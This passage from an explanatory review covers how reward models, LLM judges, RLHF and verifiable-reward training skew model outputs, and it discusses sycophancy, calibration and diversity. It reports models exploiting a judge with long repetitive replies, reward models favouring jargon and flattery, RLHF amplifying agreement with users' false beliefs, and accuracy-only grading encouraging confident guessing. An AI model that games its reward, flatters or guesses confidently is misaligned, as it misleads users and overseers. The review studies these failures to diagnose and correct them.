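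DVR also doesn't check how answers to different questions correlate, which can be a separate problem from matching the answers to each question. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on text by a group came closer to the group's real answers on single questions than a general model prompted to play a member of the group. But the fine-tuned model did slightly worse on the correlations between questions, and neither approach reproduced them well.

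### Judges and real replies

Open conversation has no list of options to count, so researchers often have another language model grade each reply. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman compared this approach with training on the likelihood of real replies in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-3B the beginning of an everyday conversation and asked it for the next line.

The judge, another copy of the same model, scored how well a reply matched the real reply's meaning and how much of the real reply's information it contained. Like exact match, this reward scores each reply regardless of how often the model produces it, so the model gets the highest reward by always giving the reply the judge scores highest on average. Likelihood training instead uses the log score, which rewards the model for matching its probabilities to how often people give each reply.

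| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Chosen over the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, even as real replies became less likely under the model. Two annotators looked at 100 conversations and never preferred a judge-trained model's reply to the real one, so real replies had not become less likely simply because the model had settled on one good reply. The models had learned to exploit the judge with long, repetitive replies, sometimes with several alternative answers in parentheses.

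Reasoning made this worse under the judge but helped under likelihood training, in which the model writes its reasoning first and is rewarded only for reasoning that makes the real reply more likely.

A better judge can avoid the worst of these failures. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model as the judge. The judge was given a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rated which one the user was more likely to have written. The reward was capped so that the simulator earned nothing extra for seeming much more human than the real user, and replies of unusual length were penalized.

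In chat conversations, people picked the simulated reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on similarity to the real reply. On Reddit discussions, the two methods did about equally well, at 50% and 52%. An AI judge rated a log-probability reward below both, but the version tested left out the part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that trains the model directly on real replies.

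These results show that a judge reward can produce convincing replies, but they don't show that the replies are as varied as people's. Each comparison covers only one of the model's replies, so a model that always gave the same convincing reply to a prompt could do just as well. A simulator that drew its replies from the real distribution of people's replies would win only half the time.

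## Reward models that turn slight preferences into near-certain outputs

The judges that scored simulated replies were language models following written instructions. Developers of chat assistants often train a judge instead, using records of which of two responses people preferred. This judge, called a *reward model*, gives any response to a prompt a single number as its score. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

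### From choices to rewards

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If a share p of people prefer A, the matching gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 60/40 preference gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

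Developers fit the reward model by maximizing the average log-probability of the recorded choices. This objective is the log score applied to pairs, and it is strictly proper. Accordingly, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting that model to the true distribution of choices recovers the true rewards.

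Many real datasets contain only one choice per pair of responses. As with single survey answers, a flexible model can then improve its training score by widening every reward gap, as if each choice were unanimous. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models typically overfit their training comparisons.

The usual test of a reward model, used in benchmarks such as RewardBench, can't detect inflated gaps because it measures only the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. In the 60/40 example, a gap of 4.05 gets the same accuracy as the correct gap of 0.405, although it implies that 98% of people prefer A. The log score does detect the inflation, since the expected penalty per choice is 0.67 for the correct gap and 1.64 for the inflated one.

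### What training does to a 60/40 preference

As with the survey rewards, maximizing the reward alone would lead the model to always give the highest-scoring response. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. Write qᵢ for the trained model's probability of giving response i, and refᵢ for the reference model's. For one prompt, training maximizes

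Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / refᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ has to equal the same constant c at the optimum:

rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ / refᵢ) − β = c.

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = refᵢ × exp(rᵢ / β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β).

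For two responses, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds times exp(gap/β). With an accurate Bradley–Terry reward, exp(gap) equals the odds that people prefer one response to the other, which are 1.5 to 1 in the 60/40 case. Dividing the gap by β raises those odds to the power 1/β. If both responses start out equally likely, β = 1 reproduces the 60/40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the preferred response 98% of the time.

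*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the preferred response, assuming the reference model assigns both responses equal probability.

| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
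| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

DPO, which trains directly on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

The trained model's output also depends on the reference model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses, but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving that response are 1.5 × 1/9, so it does so just 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 87% of the time. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that responses with equal rewards keep whatever ratio they had in the reference model. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of responses from two small models, the reference model often strongly favored one of the pair,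 possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities. So in practice, even β = 1 rarely reproduces people's preferences.

Developers often stop training before it reaches the end point these formulas describe. Stopping early limits the exaggeration but does not change the target.

Because only the ratio of the gap to β matters, a 98/2 output could mean either that the reward model inflated the gap to 4.05 and training used β = 1, or that the gap is a correct 0.405 and training used β = 0.1. A better reward model would fix only the first problem.

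### Rewards for length and jargon

Reward models can also wrongly predict which response people prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features of AI-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement with the user.

For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each of 100 questions, exaggerating that feature while keeping the rest the same. A second rewrite then removed the exaggeration, so that both versions had been through the same rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers ran the same comparisons on four open reward models, all trained on the same large collection of human choices, and on three commercial language models acting as judges.

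Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models were close to people on list formatting but disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. People chose flattering responses about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but the commercial judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the strength of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Noise in human choices would pull their correlation toward zero but not make it negative, so the models seem to reward features that people on balance slightly dislike.

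The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. Jargon may often accompany expertise in ordinary responses, which would make it a useful clue. In the controlled pairs, it came without added expertise, and people liked it less.

Like the accuracy benchmarks, these measurements record only which response got the higher reward. They show that reward models rely too much on surface features, but not how large the resulting gaps in reward are, which matters in training. If jargon adds 0.2 to a response's reward, then at β = 0.1 its odds against an otherwise equal response rise by a factor of e², or about 7.

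To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs where neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the other response as the preferred one. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people favored the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

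Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been overvaluing either feature, but the new pairs taught them to penalize both. Scores on RewardBench barely changed, so they did not reflect the gains or the overcorrection.

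### Agreement with false beliefs

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed, and work out when training increases it.

Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief in a share s of its responses and corrects it in the rest. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, and M₀ the same average over the correcting ones. The formula for the optimum then gives the share of agreeing responses after training:

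sM₁ / (sM₁ + (1 − s)M₀).

Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. When the tilt is weak (large β), this happens exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

A strong tilt gives more weight to rare responses with very high rewards. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, half of the reference model's responses agree with the user and have a reward of 1. The other half are corrections, of which 90% have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 5. The corrections average only 0.5, so under a weak tilt (β = 10) agreement rises slightly, from 50% to 51%. Under a strong tilt (β = 1), the corrections with a reward of 5 receive most of the weight, and agreement falls to 15%. More training pressure can therefore reduce sycophancy if some corrections have very high rewards.

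Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who made the choices. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Suppose people choose agreement 55% of the time in every such pair, which makes the reward gap 0.2. If the reference model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its responses, this small bias is enough to raise that to 65% in a model trained at β = 0.1.

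The reward can favor correction even when people choose agreement more often than not, because log-odds give strong rejections extra weight. If people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's earlier one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models scored all the responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

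They then used *best-of-N* selection, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement received a higher reward and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the predicted direction, since a different model wrote the responses used to sort the questions. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, though this compares only one pair of models. The measured gaps may partly reflect tone, because the instruction to support the user could also have produced warmer writing.

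The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

β × ln(M₁ / M₀),

or zero if M₁ is not larger than M₀. In the 55/45 example it is 0.2, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They did not test it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, including agreement that a response only implies, and it leaves the reference model's own sycophancy in place.

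### Matching the preferences

Xiao and colleagues aim to return the preferences themselves. They replace the usual penalty with −ln qᵢ, so that training maximizes

Σ qᵢ(rᵢ − ln qᵢ).

The added term is the entropy of the model's responses, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. The same derivation as before gives qᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Z. A reward gap of 0.405 now produces a 60/40 split, and the reference model no longer has an effect. They call this *preference matching* and prove that no other penalty achieves it, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

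Removing the reference model can make the text unreadable, because the reference model also kept the output coherent. Almost all strings of words are meaningless, and a reward model that was never trained on such strings may give them ordinary rewards. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and lower values usually indicate more natural text. With preference matching, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with preference matching and 5.48 with standard RLHF, but one of its preference-matching responses just repeated the word "thank".

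The practical version therefore applies the new penalty only to responses that the reference model considers likely enough, and keeps the old penalty for the rest. Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. These are the results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, with one of the better settings of the threshold:

| | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
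|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length of a response, in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The match improved by about 30%, but responses more than doubled in length. The penalty was meant to spread responses out, but entropy fell, possibly because the threshold concentrates the model on responses that were already likely. The model is also trained to match the reward model's preferences rather than people's. If the reward model has inflated a 60/40 preference to 98/2, a perfect match will reproduce the 98/2 split.

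Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but loosen its hold. The usual KL penalty does two jobs at once. It encourages the model to spread its probability over many responses, and it favors responses that the reference model finds likely. Both effects have the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to allow more learning also weakens the encouragement to spread. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives the spreading term its own weight α. The optimum becomes

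qᵢ = refᵢ^(β/α) × exp(rᵢ / α) / Z.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reward gap keeps its true size and the reference model has only a slight effect. If the reference model gives the preferred response 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 55% of the time, close to the 60% of people who prefer it.

In tests on Mistral-7B, this produced more varied chat responses than standard DPO and reduced quality less than raising the temperature did. But quality still dropped as α grew, and the best results came from settings well short of proportional representation.

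### The best response or a sample of opinion

Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in their preference data may explain this drop. People disagreed on 37% of the comparisons, and much of that disagreement probably comes from random error. If 60% of raters pick the better of two explanations and the other 40% misread one of them, a model that reproduces the split gives the worse explanation 40% of the time. Raising the odds to a high power acts like a majority vote, so the model gives the better explanation almost every time.

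This is the main argument for leaving the exaggeration in place. It has some force even when the disagreement is real, because always using the style that 60% of users prefer suits 60% of them, while a random 60/40 mix of styles would suit only 52%.

Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did best on easy and medium math problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than standard DPO, because varied attempts are more likely to include a method that works. Training with right-or-wrong rewards can also reduce variety.

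A majority vote removes errors only when they are independent and most people are right. It makes a shared bias worse. In the sycophancy example, a 55/45 preference for agreement more than tripled the rate of agreement with a false belief. Preference matching would not solve this either, because a model with only one agreeing and one correcting response to choose from would agree with the false belief 55% of the time. On factual questions, the reward has to be higher for correct responses, and once it is, a strong tilt toward high-reward responses is useful.

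The single best response is the right aim for factual questions, working code or medical advice, where a minority answer is usually worse. Matching the distribution suits simulated survey respondents, synthetic data and requests for many different ideas, where users depend on the whole set of outputs. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the assistant must name one policy, the optimum at β = 0.1 is to name the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. Sampling from the survey would give one user in ten only the case for tax cuts. The assistant could give every user the same response and still inform them about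 the disagreement if that response set out all four positions and their support.

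## Reinforcement learning that narrows the range of correct answers

Questions with checkable answers can have more than one right answer. A theorem may have several proofs, and several causal explanations may fit the same experimental results. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a standard way to train language models to reason, a program checks each output and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can also produce the other correct answers.

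The expected reward is the share of outputs that are correct. If a problem has two correct answers, A and B, a model that always gives A has the maximum expected reward of 1, and so does a model that gives each answer half the time. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that infinitely many distributions reach this maximum and that the reward does not favor any of them.

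### A head start of 55 to 45

Even when the reward doesn't distinguish between two correct answers, A and B, training tends to increase the share of whichever is already more common.

Suppose a model starts out wrong half the time, and its correct answers are 55% A and 45% B. The average reward is 0.5, so every correct output gets a reward 0.5 above average, and training makes that output more likely. Out of 100 outputs, training reinforces A 27.5 times on average and B 22.5 times. This difference arises only because the model produces A more often.

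Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation for this process under idealized training. Write p for the model's probability of giving an answer and a for the amount by which that answer's reward exceeds the average. Then

rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B.

At the start, this is 0.275 × 0.5 − 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.025. It is positive, so A's lead grows, and a larger lead means still more pushes for A. Solving the equations for this example, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome, gives the following path:

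| Outputs that are correct | A's share of the correct outputs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 99% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 84% |

The example suggests that training can narrow the range of correct answers without collapsing it to one, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. As wrong outputs disappear, the average reward approaches 1, so correct outputs score barely above average and training changes the model less. A model that was never wrong would, on average, keep its 55/45 split. The equation also leaves out any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

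Still, the effect can be large when one answer starts out much more likely than the others. In one of their experiments, an agent moves across a grid to one of two equally rewarded endpoints, with 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. The agent found both early in training, but after training with GRPO it went to the first nearly 100% of the time, even with a bonus for random behavior.

### When a model can't keep every correct answer

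In theory, penalizing the model for diverging from the reference model solves the problem, because equally rewarded answers then keep their original ratio. As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with its wrong outputs removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. In the example, the filtered model answers A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time.

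But a real model may not be able to represent the filtered model. Dymetman gives an example using sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The model in training chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't use the first digit to make the two match.

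With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute every probability exactly, which rules out sampling noise as a cause.

| Penalty weight β | Entropy | Share of the most common sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

As the penalty weakened, the share of valid outputs rose toward 100%, while entropy fell from about 3.1 in the reference model to 0.04. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which only require copying the previous digit. With a weaker penalty, it put almost all of its probability on 000.

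Dymetman measured the trained model's distance from the filtered model with the *forward KL divergence*, which weights each sequence by the filtered model's probability. It is large when the trained model rarely produces sequences that are common in the filtered model. This divergence grew steadily to 6.3, although a model with the same handicap could reach 1.0. The total variation distance fell at first, because the model was producing fewer invalid outputs, and then rose to 0.67, nearly twice the lowest value Dymetman found for such a model.

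The results were similar for eight randomly generated reference models. At β = 0.02, the trained models produced valid sequences 99.6% of the time on average, with a forward KL divergence of 5.9. The handicapped models closest to the target had a divergence of only 0.95 but produced valid sequences just 43% of the time. To cover all nine valid sequences without information about the first digit, a model must also produce many sequences whose ends don't match.

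The handicap is only part of the cause. When Dymetman removed it, so that the model could represent the filtered model exactly, the model still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty. Starting this training from a model already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes also matters.

### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*, which divides an answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving it. In the 55/45 example, each A gets a reward of 1/0.275, or 3.6, and each B gets 1/0.225, or 4.4. The higher reward for B makes up for its lower frequency. One of Kulkarni and colleagues' rewards for matching population shares divides the human share for an answer by the model's probability of giving it.

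Under this scaling, the model's probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards:

pᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_K).

With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct answer gets an equal share of the probability, so the target is 50/50 rather than the filtered model's 55/45. This gives an odd but correct answer the same weight as a natural one. When rewards vary, many mediocre answers can together get more probability than a few excellent ones. If ten answers have a reward of 1 and a thousand have a reward of 0.1, the mediocre ones get 91% of the probability.

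The method estimates each answer's probability by counting how often it appears in a group of samples. Sinha and colleagues added this step to GRPO and trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on three kinds of puzzle from a benchmark called HypoSpace. Each puzzle has a known list of correct answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. They measured what share of the list the trained model found over many samples.

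| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The GRPO model soon stopped finding new answers as sampling continued, while the other model kept finding them. The gains in coverage are large, but Sinha and colleagues don't report how often a single output was correct, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. They also don't give results for the untrained model, which would show how much of the narrowness came from GRPO.

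The share of causal graphs the model found also depended on the group size and on the limit on how much a rare answer's reward could grow. With only four samples per group, it found 17.6%, barely more than with GRPO. With larger groups, it found between 26% and 44%.

A search for drug-like molecules gives more evidence about quality, because it counted only distinct molecules above a set reward. Limited to 10,000 evaluations, inverse probability scaling found 7,371 molecules with a reward above 0.8, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418 for REINVENT.

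The method preserves variety only in what the researchers count as an outcome. With it, the agent in the grid experiment kept reaching both endpoints but settled on a few of the many paths to each.

### Outputs that never repeat exactly

Counting repeats doesn't work for images, since no two are exactly alike. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, divide each reward by the local density of similar outputs instead. For output i in a group, the density is

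ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between outputs i and j, and h sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. If eight images are practically identical and unlike the rest of the group, each has a density of about 8 and keeps an eighth of its reward. An image unlike all the others has a density of about 1 and keeps nearly all of it. The target is again a distribution proportional to the reward.

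In a controlled test, an agent moved across a square and earned a reward that depended on where it stopped. The reward had four equally high peaks. With GRPO, the agent always stopped at the same peak. With density scaling, it stopped at each peak 24% to 26% of the time, but its average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59.

Most of this loss in reward comes from the goal of sampling in proportion to reward. The highest possible reward is about 7.1, but a sampler that did this perfectly would average only about 3.5, because it must often stop on the slopes around the peaks. Density scaling averaged more than this because its stops were clustered too tightly around each peak.

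Shekhawat and colleagues also trained small language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator. They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, roughly the effective number of different images in a set. When the reward was based on both visual appeal and fit to the original prompt, density scaling raised the score of one model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 8.8 to 13.0 on a set of everyday image captions. The similarity between image and prompt stayed at 0.24.

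A second reward only required the similarity to exceed 0.2. With this reward, the Vendi score rose from 9.5 to 20.1, but similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The drop is understandable, since every image above the threshold earned the same reward. A method called CADS, which needs no reinforcement learning, varies the prompt's influence while the image is forming. It reached a Vendi score of 12.9 with a similarity of 0.26. Its images were as varied as those of the first density-scaled model and fit the prompts more closely.

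In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) encourage diversity without setting a target distribution. They add a bonus for images that differ from the others in their group, put random noise into the prompts, and leave outlying samples out of training. At equal levels of fit to the task, their method gave 4% to 81% more diversity than the competing methods.

### Matching a distribution within a group of answers

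In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add a distribution-level objective to GRPO for reasoning tasks. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each a target share of

exp(rᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / α),

where α controls how strongly the target favors high rewards. It then compares these targets with the model's own relative preferences among the same answers and adds the mean squared difference to the training loss. Equally good answers have equal targets. With α = 1, an answer with a reward of 1 has a target only 2.7 times that of an answer with a reward of 0, so GRPO still has to do most of the work of removing wrong answers.

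DMPO compares answers by their average log-probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. This makes the match much looser than one based on the probabilities of whole answers. If two 400-token answers differ by 0.01 in this average, DMPO treats them as almost equally likely, yet one is about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as the other.

The main tests used hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The score compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO raised the score from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems given as text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

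Single answers therefore improved, but it isn't clear that greater variety was the reason. These scores don't measure how many different good solutions the model finds over many samples, and DMPO's outputs had lower entropy than GRPO's. On the image problems, the matching term without GRPO scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. Longer responses could also explain the improvement, since the GRPO model's responses shrank to under 200 tokens while DMPO's stayed around 400.

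### Scoring batches of images

A separate team, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, take their target from outside the model: a collection of real photographs. Their reward uses the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID), which compares numerical features of two sets of images. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance would be

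(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

A set of images with too little spread therefore scores badly even if its average is right.

Researchers usually compute FID on 50,000 images, which would be too slow to repeat throughout training and would give all of those images the same reward. Li and colleagues generate a reference set of 5,000 images and replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes. The reward for those 50 images is the negative of the recomputed FID. Every ten training steps, they regenerate the reference set with the current model. Calculating the FID takes about 8% of each training step's time.

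They tested this on SiT, an image generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its FID (lower is better) was 8.30 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding each image separately for predicted human preference worsened FID to 34.26, and the images became very similar and often had strange rainbow patterns. The batch reward improved FID to 5.77.

Using FID as the reward should improve FID, but a distance based on a different image-recognition network also fell, by 28.5%. *Precision*, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 69.8% to 72.9%. *Recall*, the share of real images that resemble generated ones, fell from 75.3% to 72.6%, while a related measure, coverage, rose from 87.0% to 89.5%. So individual images improved, but the range of images stayed about the same instead of widening.

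The method needs a reference collection with the right mix of images, and Li and colleagues tested it only on fixed categories such as lions and balloons. The gains also mostly vanished when the model generated images with a faster deterministic procedure instead of the randomized one used in training. Earlier, *DRAGON* (Bai et al., 2025) trained music generators with rewards for whole sets of outputs and found that rewards based on example sets worked about as well as rewards from trained models.

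### When one correct answer is enough

Narrowing may do no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer. Shekhawat and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a few high-reward outcomes is desirable in conventional control problems. In Dymetman's experiment, the collapsed model is a better choice than the more representative one for anyone who needs a single valid sequence.

Narrowing matters more when people can draw several answers and check them. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems on the first attempt. One always solves the same half, and the other has a 50% chance on every problem. After eight independent attempts per problem, the first has still solved only 50%, while the second has solved about 99.6% on average. A model that has narrowed to one method resembles the first on new problems where that method fails.

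Dymetman cites several studies in which training with verifiable rewards raised language models' accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems they solved at least once in many attempts. That share sometimes fell below its level before training.

Narrowing also increases the harm that a checker's mistake can do. If 10% of a varied model's accepted answers to a problem are wrong, a user who samples one has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer, and a second sample may disagree with the first. A model that has settled on one of the wrong answers gives it to every user. It may also express high confidence in that answer, because the same rewards can make models overconfident.

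## Stated probabilities under correctness rewards and rankings

A model that gives every user the same answer does less harm if it also gives an accurate probability that the answer is right. Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage this, because the reward, like accuracy, doesn't depend on the confidence the model states.

The same reward favors guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade answers this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines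 to answer. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for one researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and withheld its answer if the two answers disagreed. Errors and accuracy both fell, so a developer who ranks model versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

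Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it. When they did this, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. But with a single known penalty, a model only has to determine whether its chance of being right is above one threshold, so the scoring doesn't reward it for stating what that chance is.

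### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call this *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

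p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Stating 1.0 earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

The formula also shows why the penalty doesn't reward worse answers. A model that states its true chance of being right earns p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

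Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, connect such rewards to a set of exams that penalize wrong answers. Each exam has its own threshold t, gives one point for a correct answer and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. The model states its confidence q once, and its answer counts only in the exams where t is below q. If an exam with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. If the model overstates its confidence, its answer also counts in exams where it can expect to lose points.

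Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. This average is the *expected calibration error*, and 0 is perfect.

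| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-trained model got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming to be certain every time. Its calibration error was lower than before training only because more of its answers were right. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's stated confidence identified the correct one no more often than chance, while RLCR's did so 69% of the time.

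On mathematics problems, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). Using a separate model trained to estimate confidence gave equally good calibration on these problems and separated right answers from wrong ones better, but it requires training and running two models instead of one.

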